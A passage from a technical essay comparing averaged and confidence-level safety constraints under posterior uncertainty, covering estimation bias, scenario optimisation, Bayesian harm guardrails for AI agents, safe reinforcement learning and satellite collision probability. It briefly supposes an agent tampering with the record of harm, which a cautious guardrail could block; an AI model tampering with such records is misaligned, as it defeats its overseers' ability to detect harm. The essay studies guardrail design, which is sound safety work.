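| Confidence, no violations | 135 | 1,176 | 158,760 | almost 0 |
| Confidence, at most 22 violations per hypothesis | 135 | 5,000 | 675,000 | 0.96 |

The shortcut satisfies the confidence constraint with a posterior probability of 0.97, but even the last test almost always rejects it. The shortcut passes only if none of the 135 draws is the large zone, and the chance of that is 0.016. Reliably distinguishing 0.97 from 0.95 takes about 2,000 hypotheses.

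Some ways of checking the confidence constraint take less computation. By Markov's inequality, an average risk of at most εβ = 0.0005 is enough, and a single loop with about 12,400 clean runs establishes this. The detour's average risk is four times that limit, so this method can't show that it meets the constraint. If there are few hypotheses, the designers can skip the outer loop. The robot has only three possible zones with known posterior probabilities, so three estimates of v(θ) are enough to check both constraints. If the designers know the probabilities of all the robot's movements, they can compute v(θ) without simulation by working backwards from the end of the run and treating each forbidden cell as a place where the run stops.

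### Why more hypotheses don't cure too few runs

The nested estimate has a bias that the single loop lacks. Suppose v(θ) is 0.008 under every hypothesis, so the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ 0.01 is 1. With 100 simulated runs per hypothesis, the estimate of v(θ) is at most 0.01 when at most one run has a violation, which happens 81% of the time. The nested procedure therefore gives a confidence of about 0.81, however many hypotheses it draws. If v(θ) is 0.012 under every hypothesis, the true confidence is 0, but the procedure gives about 0.66.

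The bias arises because the procedure applies a threshold to a noisy estimate of v(θ). Noise can push estimates across the threshold more often in one direction than in the other, so averaging the yes-or-no results does not cancel the noise as averaging the estimates themselves would.

For a posterior in which v(θ) has a smooth density near ε, the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The random error from drawing only K hypotheses shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The mean squared error is therefore roughly

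a/K + b/M²

for constants a and b that depend on the problem. With a fixed budget of T = KM runs, this is smallest when M grows like T^(1/3) and K like T^(2/3), and the typical error then falls like T^(−1/3). Halving it takes eight times as many runs, whereas the single loop needs only four times as many. If v(θ) is never close to ε, as on the shortcut, the bias disappears much faster.

For the average risk, extra runs under the same hypothesis are mostly a waste. The variance of the estimate is

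( M · Var[ v(θ) | D ] + E[ v(θ)(1 − v(θ)) | D ] ) / T

so one run per hypothesis is best for a given number of runs. The exception is a posterior from which each draw is expensive, because several runs per draw may then save time overall.

### Averaging the cost map, and where it fails

A planner has to search through many policies, and simulating each one separately would take too long. For one version of the averaged constraint, there is an efficient shortcut. Suppose the designers know how the robot moves and want to limit the expected number of steps it takes on forbidden ground. Let n(s) be the expected number of steps in cell s under a policy, and let c_θ(s) be 1 if hypothesis θ forbids s and 0 otherwise. The expected count, averaged over the posterior, is

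E[ Σ n(s) c_θ(s) | D ] = Σ n(s) c̄(s)

where c̄(s) is the posterior probability that s is forbidden. The planner can replace all the hypotheses with this one averaged map. In the yard, the map has the value 1 for the middle patch, 0.10 for the eastern strip and 0.03 for the northern corner. The result is an ordinary constrained decision process, in which an agent maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, recall that such a problem converts to a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

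The averaged map does not determine the probability that a path enters at least one unsafe cell. Suppose a path crosses 50 cells, each unsafe with posterior probability 0.01. If a single hypothesis makes all 50 unsafe, the probability is 0.01. If the cells are independently unsafe, it is 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39. If 50 different hypotheses each make a different cell unsafe, it is 0.50. All three cases have the same averaged map and the same expected number of unsafe cells on the path, 0.5.

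The expected count is still a safe substitute because, by the union bound, it is never lower than the probability of at least one violation. But it can be far too cautious. With α = 0.01, a planner that limits the expected count would reject the path even in the first case, where the path satisfies the averaged constraint exactly.

To compute the correct risk, the planner has to keep track of which hypotheses the run has already violated. At the end of the run, it adds up the posterior probabilities of those hypotheses, and the expected value of this total is the average risk. For the delivery robot, the planner only needs to store one number because the zones are nested. The total is 0.03 if the robot has entered only the corner, 0.10 if it has entered the strip but not the middle patch, and 1 if it has entered the middle patch. A second step in the strip or a visit to the corner after the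 strip doesn't increase the total. If the robot learns nothing about the zone during the run, the problem is again an ordinary constrained decision process, with a larger set of states.

Xu and Mannor use the same technique for the aleatory problem of reaching a target total reward with a given probability. In their example, the first step earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. In the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that earns +1 or −2 with equal chance. Either fixed choice gives a total of at least 0 with probability 0.5. An agent that remembers its total can take the certain 0 after a gain and the gamble after a loss, which raises the probability to 0.75.

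Planning with such memory can take a lot of computation. Xu and Mannor prove that their problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Their method is fast only if the rewards take a moderate number of values. Similarly, if 20 forbidden zones overlap arbitrarily, the planner could have to distinguish up to 2^20, or about a million, combinations of violated hypotheses. Averaging over the posterior is therefore always easy when checking a policy, but not always when optimising one.

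### Choosing which hypotheses to satisfy

Under the confidence constraint, a policy may exceed the limit ε under some hypotheses, provided that their total posterior probability is at most β. The planner has to choose these hypotheses while it searches for a policy. With 100 equally probable hypotheses and β = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose five.

This choice makes the set of acceptable policies non-convex and therefore awkward to search. The western and southern routes both satisfy the confidence constraint, although each is too risky under a different hypothesis with posterior probability 0.04. Suppose each route's violation probability is 0.4 under that hypothesis and 0 under all others. A robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose between the routes has a violation probability of 0.2 under both hypotheses, so its policy is too risky with posterior probability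 0.08 and fails the confidence constraint. But a mixture of two policies that satisfy the averaged constraint always satisfies it too. In this example, the average risk is 0.016 for each route and for the coin toss.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this kind of problem for an agent that is unsure of its rewards or the effects of its actions. Xu and Mannor explain the criterion using many identical machines that share one unknown parameter. The planner is indifferent to chance variation on any single machine but wants a high probability that the average over all the machines reaches a target. The delivery robot's repeated runs in one yard have the same structure.

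The planner chooses a policy π and a performance level y together, in the form given by Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*:

maximise y subject to P( ρ(π, θ) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − β

Here ρ(π, θ) is the expected return of π under hypothesis θ. If the reward is −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, ρ(π, θ) is −v(θ), as before, and the solution gives the smallest ε at which any policy can satisfy the confidence constraint.

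Delage and Mannor found some forms of uncertainty "efficiently solvable and others highly intractable", and Behzadian and colleagues cite them for the result that the general problem is NP-hard. A normal posterior over the costs of individual cells shows what a solvable case looks like. The expected cost of a policy is then a weighted sum of normal variables and so is itself normal. Requiring it to stay within a limit with 95% posterior probability amounts to

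mean + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ limit

and this condition is convex. Correlations between cells matter here, although they don't affect the mean. For a path through 50 cells, each with a mean cost of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001, the left side is 0.062 if the costs are independent and 0.132 if they are perfectly correlated. A violation probability usually isn't a weighted sum of unknown costs, however, so this formula does not carry over to v(θ).

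For a finite list of hypotheses, the planner can represent each decision to give one up as a variable z(θ) that is either 0 or 1:

v(θ) ≤ ε + z(θ) for every θ, and Σ p(θ | D) z(θ) ≤ β

Standard mixed-integer solvers handle many problems of this type if v(θ) has a manageable form, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of hypotheses.

Grouping the hypotheses reduces that number. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Cordiano, Jafarian and De Schutter, 2025) divides the range of an uncertain quantity into K regions. The solver picks regions whose total probability reaches the required level, and the decision must satisfy the constraint everywhere in them. More regions bring the solution closer to the optimum but take more computing time. Applied to a posterior, this method resembles the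 box-based planning of Chou and colleagues, in which the planner also chooses which blocks of hypotheses to satisfy.

### Planning against one fixed credible set

A planner can choose which hypotheses to cover before it optimises the policy. It takes a credible set that holds at least 1 − β of the posterior and looks for a policy with v(θ) ≤ ε for every hypothesis θ in the set. Any such policy satisfies the confidence constraint, because v(θ) ≤ ε then holds with posterior probability at least 1 − β.

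Behzadian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for returns. If a set contains 1 − β of the posterior probability, the worst return over that set is a lower bound on the true return with posterior probability at least 1 − β. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) takes the same approach with a confidence region computed from observations of the process, and finds the policy with the best worst-case performance by solving conic programs of moderate size. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* also selects a set of posterior samples with the required total weight once, before planning, and enforces the constraints on all of them. This keeps the planning problem convex.

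However, a planner that fixes its credible set in advance may rule out good policies. Suppose there are 100 corridors and 100 equally probable hypotheses, each of which blocks a different corridor. With β = 0.05, every corridor satisfies the confidence constraint, since it is blocked with probability only 0.01. But the planner leaves out five hypotheses before comparing the corridors, and must then avoid every corridor blocked by the other 95. This leaves only five corridors, which include the shortest one only by chance.

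The loss usually grows with the number of unknowns. Suppose the posterior is normal and the constraint depends on a single weighted sum of the unknowns, which must stay below a limit. The confidence constraint requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations. The usual 95% credible set is an ellipsoid, and satisfying the constraint throughout it requires a larger margin:

| Number of unknowns | Margin with the ellipsoid, in standard deviations |
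|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 11.15 |

The ellipsoid protects against errors in every direction, though only one direction matters for this constraint. Behzadian and colleagues argue that a set's width in the direction that affects the return matters much more than its volume. In one of their examples, an action has three possible outcomes with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Moving probability between the first two doesn't change the expected reward, so a good set can be wide in that direction but should be narrow where the third probability varies. They bound the possible loss by the set's largest width in the relevant direction, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor per step. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the width by 100.

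The robust problem is NP-hard for general sets, so planners often use rectangular sets, which make it tractable by letting the worst case vary independently for each state and action. But rectangular sets can combine worst cases from different hypotheses, even if no single hypothesis contains them all. If each of 50 hypotheses forbids a different cell, a rectangular planner treats all 50 cells as forbidden.

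### Planning with samples from the posterior

Most real posteriors have no simple formula, so planners work with samples. One method is to draw several thousand hypotheses and require the policy to be acceptable under 95% of them. Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Methods for Stochastically Constrained System Design Problems*, show that this can turn a convex problem into a non-convex one. In their example, two unknowns have a normal posterior with a slight negative correlation, and a weighted sum of them must stay below 1 with posterior probability 0.9. The exact set of acceptable weights is convex, but the set computed from posterior samples has an irregular boundary, and a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

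The paper uses the confidence form of the constraint, since its formula limits the posterior probability that a constraint fails. The abstract's term "posterior predictive integral" might suggest the averaged constraint instead. For the staffing problem, the paper also tests the simplest alternative, planning with the single most likely arrival and service rates. In 100 simulated repetitions, the number of servers chosen this way broke the cap on waiting customers in 52% to 62% of cases, with no clear improvement as the number of observations rose from 50 to 400.

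Jaiswal and colleagues propose variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. A common family treats the unknowns as independent. In their example, this gives a smooth, convex set of acceptable decisions, but the set can include decisions that fail under the true posterior when the unknowns are positively correlated. If two unknowns have a correlation of 0.1 and equal weights, a decision that just reaches 90% confidence under the approximation has 89% under the true posterior. With a correlation of 0.9, it has only 66%. Posteriors over forbidden ground tend to have strong positive correlations, since neighbouring cells are usually forbidden together.

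More data help if the approximation also approaches the truth. Jaiswal and colleagues bound the probability of accepting a decision that breaks the true constraint by the sum of two terms, one for the limited data and one for the distance between the approximation and the posterior. In their 2020 paper, they also asserted that the solution converges almost surely to the solution for the true parameters, but in their 2021 paper they withdrew this claim and proved the weaker property of convergence in probability.

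The scenario approach keeps the problem convex in a different way, by requiring the solution to satisfy every sample. Applied to a posterior, it draws N independent hypotheses and finds the best policy with v(θ) ≤ ε under all of them. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, review the main guarantee. Let V be the posterior probability that the solution is too risky. For a convex problem with d decision variables,

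P( V > β ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) β^i (1 − β)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and the probability on the left refers to the random draw of the samples. With d = 1 the right-hand side is (1 − β)^N, the same as in the check of a fixed policy, so 135 hypotheses keep it below 0.001 for β = 0.05. Ten decision variables require 447 hypotheses, and fifty require about 1,480. The planner still has to compute v(θ) for each one. The bound also assumes independent samples, whereas the usual algorithms for sampling from a posterior produce a chain in which each sample depends on the previous one.

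Requiring a plan to satisfy every sample is stricter than the constraint itself. The constraint allows the shortcut to fail under the large zone, but there is a 0.98 probability that at least one of 135 samples will be the large zone, in which case the planner will reject the shortcut. Drawing more samples makes rejection more likely.

### When the same samples choose the policy

The sample sizes for checking a policy assume the designers fixed the policy before drawing the samples. If a planner uses the samples to choose the policy, it tends to pick one that happens to look safe on them. Suppose it tests 1,000 candidates, all with an average risk just above the limit of 0.01. Each has a 0.2% chance of completing 619 runs without a violation. If the results are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one candidate does so, and the planner will choose that one. Retesting a single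 policy with new random numbers until it passes has the same effect.

For a finite list of candidates, the correction is cheap. Dividing the simulation error of 0.002 among 1,000 policies raises the number of clean runs from 619 to 1,306, only about double, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a continuous range of policies, the scenario bound makes the correction through d. Cordiano and colleagues instead protect every possible choice of regions at once. To estimate the probabilities of all combinations of K regions within δ, except with probability η, they need

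N ≥ ( K ln 2 + ln(1/η) ) / (2δ²)

samples. The term K ln 2 is the logarithm of 2^K, the number of combinations the solver might choose. With 20 regions, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this comes to about 104,000 samples, however many decision variables there are.

The problem is worse if the planner may also discard samples, as it would to use the allowance β. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) shows that discarding the samples whose removal most improves the objective gives less confidence that the solution satisfies the chance constraint than discarding the same number at random. Cannon therefore solves the problem with one set of samples and counts the violations on a fresh set. The fresh samples had no influence on the solution, so they test it as they would any fixed policy. For the averaged constraint, 619 clean runs are then enough again, provided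 that the planner doesn't try another policy whenever one fails.

Garatti and Campi point out that the scenario bound describes how well the method performs on average over possible sets of samples, not the risk of a particular solution. After solving a problem, a user might notice that only one sample restricted the solution and want to claim a lower risk for it. Garatti and Campi construct an example in which any solution determined by a single sample violates nearly all new constraints, although this case is extremely rare. They conclude that no useful claim of this kind is possible without prior information, but that a fairly mild prior on how many samples determine the solution is enough to permit one.

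This selection effect does not affect an exact posterior calculation. For the delivery robot, the average risk and the confidence of every route follow from three posterior probabilities and the violation probabilities v(θ). If the designers calculate the average risk and confidence exactly for a million routes and choose the route that looks best, its numbers remain as correct as they were before the choice, because each was already calculated for that route given the data D.

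## What happened when averaged and cautious guardrails were tested side by side?

A guardrail checks each action just before the agent takes it, whereas a planner judges a whole policy before the agent acts. The guardrail blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. That estimate can be an average over the posterior or something more pessimistic. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of guardrail on the same task.

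### The committee member who is outvoted

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will do harm. Averaging these estimates gives every member an equal vote, which works if most members agree with the one who is right. But if nine members out of ten put the probability of harm at 0, and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 0.5, the average is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

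The highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the correct one, so a guardrail that limits the highest estimate also limits the true probability of harm, even though nobody knows which member is right. The drawback is that even a member with a far-fetched theory can veto an action. To address this, the paper counts only the members whose theories are still plausible given the posterior.

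### Which hypotheses stay in the set

In the formal version, the committee members become hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to both the data and harm. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and goes down the list. It keeps the n-th hypothesis, θ_n, if

p(θ_n | D) ≥ κ · [ p(θ_1 | D) + … + p(θ_n | D) ]

where κ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this cutoff α, but it is unrelated to the limit on average risk.) An action passes if its probability of harm is acceptable under every hypothesis in this plausible set.

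For the delivery robot, the posterior probabilities of the small, medium and large zones are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. With κ = 0.05, the set includes the medium zone, because 0.07/0.97 = 0.072 is above κ, and excludes the large zone, because 0.03/1.00 = 0.03 is below it. At a limit of 0.01, the guardrail approves the shortcut and rejects the ordinary route, as the confidence constraint did. With κ = 0.02, the set also includes the large zone, and the guardrail rejects the shortcut too.

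The guarantee depends on how far bad luck can push down the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. Suppose the zone really is large, which had a prior probability of 0.12. With probability 0.1 a driver crosses the eastern strip anyway, and the large zone's probability falls to 0.03. With probability 0.9 the driver stays off the strip, and it rises to 0.18. The average of the reciprocal does not change:

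0.1 × 1/0.03 + 0.9 × 1/0.18 = 8.33 = 1/0.12

Bengio and colleagues prove that when the data come from the true hypothesis θ*, the reciprocal of its posterior probability never increases on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of θ* never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrive and even if the agent's actions affect what it observes.

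If κ < δ p(θ*), the true hypothesis then stays in the set, because any hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least κ passes the test above. The bound on harm follows directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P( harm | θ* ) ≤ the highest P( harm | θ ) in the plausible set

For this guarantee to hold with 95% probability whichever zone is the true one, the robot's designers need κ below 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006. The set then still contains all three zones after the robot drives across the strip, and only the long detour passes.

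The paper also derives a cruder bound, the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability divided by δ p(θ*). For the shortcut, if δ = 0.05 and the zone is large, this gives 0.012/0.006 = 2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. A third result covers independent observations from a fixed source. With enough data, the hypothesis with the largest product gives a harm probability at least as high as the true hypothesis does, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. For the shortcut, the hypothesis with the largest product is the large zone, so a guardrail built on this result would use a harm probability of 0.40.

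### A guarantee about data, given the truth

Unlike the confidence constraint, the guarantee for the plausible set is stated for a fixed true hypothesis, and its 1 − δ is a probability over the datasets that hypothesis could produce. This kind of guarantee is about coverage, which is how often a procedure's statement is true across such datasets.

The robot example shows how the two can differ. After the drive across the strip, a planner with β = 0.05 can leave out the large zone. But if the zone is large, one driver in ten will cross the strip, and each time, a plausible set with κ = 0.05 excludes the true hypothesis.

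A single δ in the coverage guarantee covers all actions at all times, whereas the allowance β in the confidence constraint did not cover a robot that alternated between two routes. However, the coverage guarantee requires designers to have a lower bound on the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With a million equally probable hypotheses, a 95% guarantee requires κ to be below 0.00000005.

The plausible set may also hold very little of the posterior. If 1,024 hypotheses are equally probable, the n-th hypothesis on the list has 1/n of the total probability of the first n, so a cutoff of 0.05 keeps only 20 hypotheses, which together hold about 2% of the posterior. Even if an action is safe under all 20, the posterior confidence that it is safe could be as low as 2%.

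With a small enough cutoff, however, the set keeps hypotheses that the data can't distinguish. Bengio and colleagues consider one hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the data don't change their relative odds. If the set contains both, and the first counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. An averaging guardrail might not, because if the prior favours the second hypothesis by 99 to 1, and only the first treats tampering as harm, the average risk of tampering is about 0.01.

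### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the ten arms has ten visible features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is how many of those features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with all 1,024 possible lists equally probable and updates the posterior after each reward.

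If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends in a "death". Bengio and colleagues set this threshold at the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They compare this to a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 actions and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

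Each of the four guardrails rejects an action when its estimate of the harm probability exceeds a rejection threshold:

- The *averaging* guardrail uses the posterior predictive probability of harm, which is the average over all hypotheses.
- The *plausible-set* guardrail uses the highest probability of harm in the set.
- The *largest-product* guardrail uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, although the data here don't meet the conditions of the theorem behind it.
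- The *cheating* guardrail uses the true hidden list.

The averages over 10,000 episodes showed the following pattern.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging | none at low thresholds, many at higher ones | generally lower than with cheating |
| Plausible set, κ near 1 | many | rises with the risk, but starts to fall at a threshold of 0.1 |
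| Plausible set, middling κ | sometimes more than with averaging, sometimes fewer | similar to averaging |
| Plausible set, κ near 0 | few, even at higher thresholds | low |
| Largest product | few | low |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. If every action has a 0.1 probability of harm, the chance of a death within 25 actions is 1 − 0.9^25 = 0.93. To keep that chance to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.002.

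The plausible-set guardrail is cautious only if κ is low. At κ = 1, the set contains just the most probable hypothesis, so the guardrail has the same weakness as a planner that relies on a single best guess. At intermediate values of κ, neither the plausible-set guardrail nor the averaged one was consistently better.

The test's design favours averaging. The hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the average risk was also the real frequency of explosions. An averaging guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 therefore keeps the death rate to at most 1 − 0.99^25 = 0.22, whatever the agent does. The plausible-set guarantee is meant to hold for each hidden list separately, but a death rate averaged over all lists doesn't measure whether it does. The experiment also cannot show how the guardrails would compare if the prior were wrong.

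### Why low cutoffs stop the agent

Each hidden list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the guarantee for the plausible set holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024κ. That lower bound is above zero only when κ is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and it reaches 95% only when κ is down to about 0.00005.

At any cutoff this low, the set starts with all 1,024 hypotheses, including the one under which every feature yields reward. With randomly drawn features, the explosion level is about 4.1, so if every feature yields reward, an arm with five 1s, the typical number, explodes about 80% of the time. The next table compares the averaging guardrail with one that uses the worst of all 1,024 hypotheses. For each guardrail, it shows the most 1s an arm can have and still be allowed as the first action, and the share of episodes in which at least one arm is allowed at that point.

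| Rejection threshold | Averaging: most 1s allowed | Averaging: episodes that can start | Worst case: most 1s allowed | Worst case: episodes that can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 99% | 2 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 43% | 1 | 10% |

So whenever the plausible-set guarantee is informative, more than half of all episodes end before the first action, even at the lenient threshold of 0.1. In the remaining episodes, the agent has to begin with arms that have few features, which reveal little about the hidden list. The largest-product guardrail starts out the same way, because when all hypotheses are equally probable, the most pessimistic hypothesis has the largest product. This is much of the reason both guardrails are extremely cautious.

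Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. They ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random and explosions did not end the episode. At the larger cutoffs, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but it was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, although a guardrail's accuracy matters most for dangerous ones.

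The paper lists overcaution first among its open problems. Some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The paper suggests that a mentor could counter this by demonstrating safe behaviour. Computation is another obstacle, since approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

### A later guardrail that uses the average

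A newer proposal uses the posterior predictive probability. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from developing goals. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm, once assuming the answer is released and once assuming it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount.

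This rule limits the increase in risk but not the risk itself. Suppose the log-odds of harm may rise by at most 0.69, which doubles the odds, and a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.01 implies that the answer is certain to cause harm, while all the others imply that it makes no difference. If the probability of harm without the answer is 0.0001, releasing the answer raises the average probability to about 0.01 and the log-odds by 4.6, so the guardrail withholds it. If the probability without the answer is already 0.2, releasing it raises the average to 0.208 and the log-odds by only 0.05, so the guardrail releases the answer.

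The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its answers would raise the log-odds of harm over a whole deployment by more than a chosen threshold, even with the guardrail in place. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase this share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that this product should be small, but note that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

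The theorem also measures harm under the posterior, not under the true distribution that generates the data, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state explicitly. Their theorems leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect a hazard. In the robot's case, a perfect predictor would put the risk of the shortcut at 0.013 even if the zone is large and the true risk is 0.40. A guardrail that capped this average at 0.02 would approve the shortcut, even though one committee member is correct about the risk. The paper also excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, harm from misuse, and the possibility that someone has rigged the prior or the data.

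As in the bandit, small risks can add up, so a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the whole deployment. The paper has to assume the deployment-wide limit, even for an exact posterior. For example, if 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, and a probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.015. The paper mentions dividing a total risk budget among the answers as one option.

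### The worst of five models

Another comparison, from safe reinforcement learning, involves an agent that is uncertain about both how its environment works and what counts as unsafe. LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) present in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, learns a model of the environment from camera images and keeps an approximate posterior over the model's parameters. To evaluate a policy, it simulates the policy in five models drawn from this posterior. It then uses the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety.

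The highest of five estimates is only a moderately strict standard. If a policy breaks the cost limit in 5% of the posterior, there is a 77% chance that all five draws miss that 5%. On average, the highest of five draws lies at the 83rd percentile, so the rule resembles a confidence constraint with β of about 0.17, applied to expected cost.

In tests by As and colleagues, simulated robots had to avoid obstacles in six tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. LAMBDA's average cost ranged from 9.1 to 23.1, and it was the only algorithm in the main comparison to stay within the limit on every task. The researchers then replaced both of LAMBDA's maxima with averages over the five models. The original version generally found safer policies with higher rewards. On PointButton1, the averaging version failed altogether, while the original earned a reward of 5.4 at a cost of 21.7.

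This result can't be credited to the pessimistic constraint alone, because the averaging version also dropped the optimistic reward estimate. As and colleagues included that estimate to make the agent explore, and poor exploration alone could explain the failure on PointButton1. To isolate the effect of the constraint, an experiment would have to keep the optimistic reward estimate and average only the cost.

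### More and less pessimism

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm with a separate setting, λ, that controls how pessimistic it is about safety. The agent starts with a conservative policy that it can always fall back on. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, it switches to the fallback. The forecast is the expected cost under the average model plus λ times the model's uncertainty along the way.

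Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, this forecast is at least as high as the cost under the worst model in a set. The set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and with that probability every episode stays within the budget. The argument resembles the one for the plausible set, except that the set's coverage is assumed here rather than derived from a prior.

To see how much reward pessimism sacrifices, Wendl and colleagues varied λ on a task in which a cart swings up a pole while staying between two lines. Larger values kept the agent within the budget more reliably, and smaller values earned somewhat more reward. None of these degrees of caution is the averaged constraint. Even λ = 0 would use the cost under the average model, which can differ greatly from the average of the costs under the individual models. For example, if a car drifts into the left wall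 under one model and into the right wall under another, it drives straight ahead and hits nothing under the average of the two, even though it crashes under both.

On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout learning in five repetitions and ended with about twice the reward of the fallback policy. The agent could keep learning despite its pessimism because, whenever a new action looked too risky, it could continue with the fallback policy and collect data. The bandit agent had no fallback policy, so its episode ended once the guardrail had rejected all ten arms.

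## What is left of each guarantee when the posterior is vague or wrong?

Both constraints limit quantities that the planner computes from its posterior. In the tests by Chou and colleagues and in the exploding bandit, the posterior was right by design. Outside such tests, a posterior can be so spread out that it barely locates the danger, or it can be wrong because of a poor prior, a poor model of the demonstrator or a missing hypothesis.

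### Satellites that look safer with worse data

Satellite operators know the problem of vague posteriors well. When two orbiting objects are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate how close they will come and compute a probability of collision. The uncertainty comes from errors in the tracking data, so it is epistemic. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how the computed probability depends on the quality of those data.

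Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, D their estimated separation and S the standard deviation of the position error in each direction. The objects collide if their true separation is less than R. If D is larger than R and S is tiny, the computed collision probability is close to zero. As S grows, the probability first rises, because a collision becomes compatible with the data. Then it falls, because the posterior spreads over an area much larger than the objects. Engineers call this fall *probability dilution*.

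For a given S, the computed probability is highest when D = 0, that is, when the best estimate is a head-on collision:

maximum collision probability = 1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

At S = 10R this is 0.005, so the analyst will always compute at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. According to Balch and colleagues, S/R is usually above ten, because position errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only a few metres across.

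Operators do not take these probabilities at face value. NASA's conjunction team treated any value above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often that threshold would catch a real head-on collision if the tracking errors varied at random. The detection rate is 91.2% at S = 10R and 64.8% at S = 20R. For large S, the rate is 1 minus the ratio of the threshold to the maximum probability, which at 10R gives 1 − 0.00044/0.005 = 0.912. Above about 34R the rate is zero, because the maximum probability is below the threshold and no data can trigger the alarm. For objects with a combined radius of 5 m, that happens at an error of about 170 m. With a lower threshold, the rate would still fall to zero, but at a larger error.

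The same arithmetic would be correct if the spread were aleatory, meaning real randomness in the motion. Balch and colleagues imagine a satellite that would certainly collide, except that its faulty thruster pushes it in a random direction. Stronger pushes do make a miss more likely, but recomputing the orbit from worse data does not move the satellite.

### The same effect with a learned constraint

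Suppose the delivery robot must keep off a disc of radius 1 m, perhaps a newly seeded patch of lawn. The posterior for the disc's centre is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction. The planner considers a long straight path through the best estimate of the centre. There is no wind, so the robot breaks the rule exactly when the true centre lies within 1 m of the path. Only the sideways error matters, and with Z a standard normal variable,

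P( violation | D ) = P( |Z| < 1/σ )

The collision probability is 0.080 for σ = 10 m and 0.008 for σ = 100 m. At a limit of 1%, the path fails in the first case and passes in the second, although it runs through the disc's most probable position in both.

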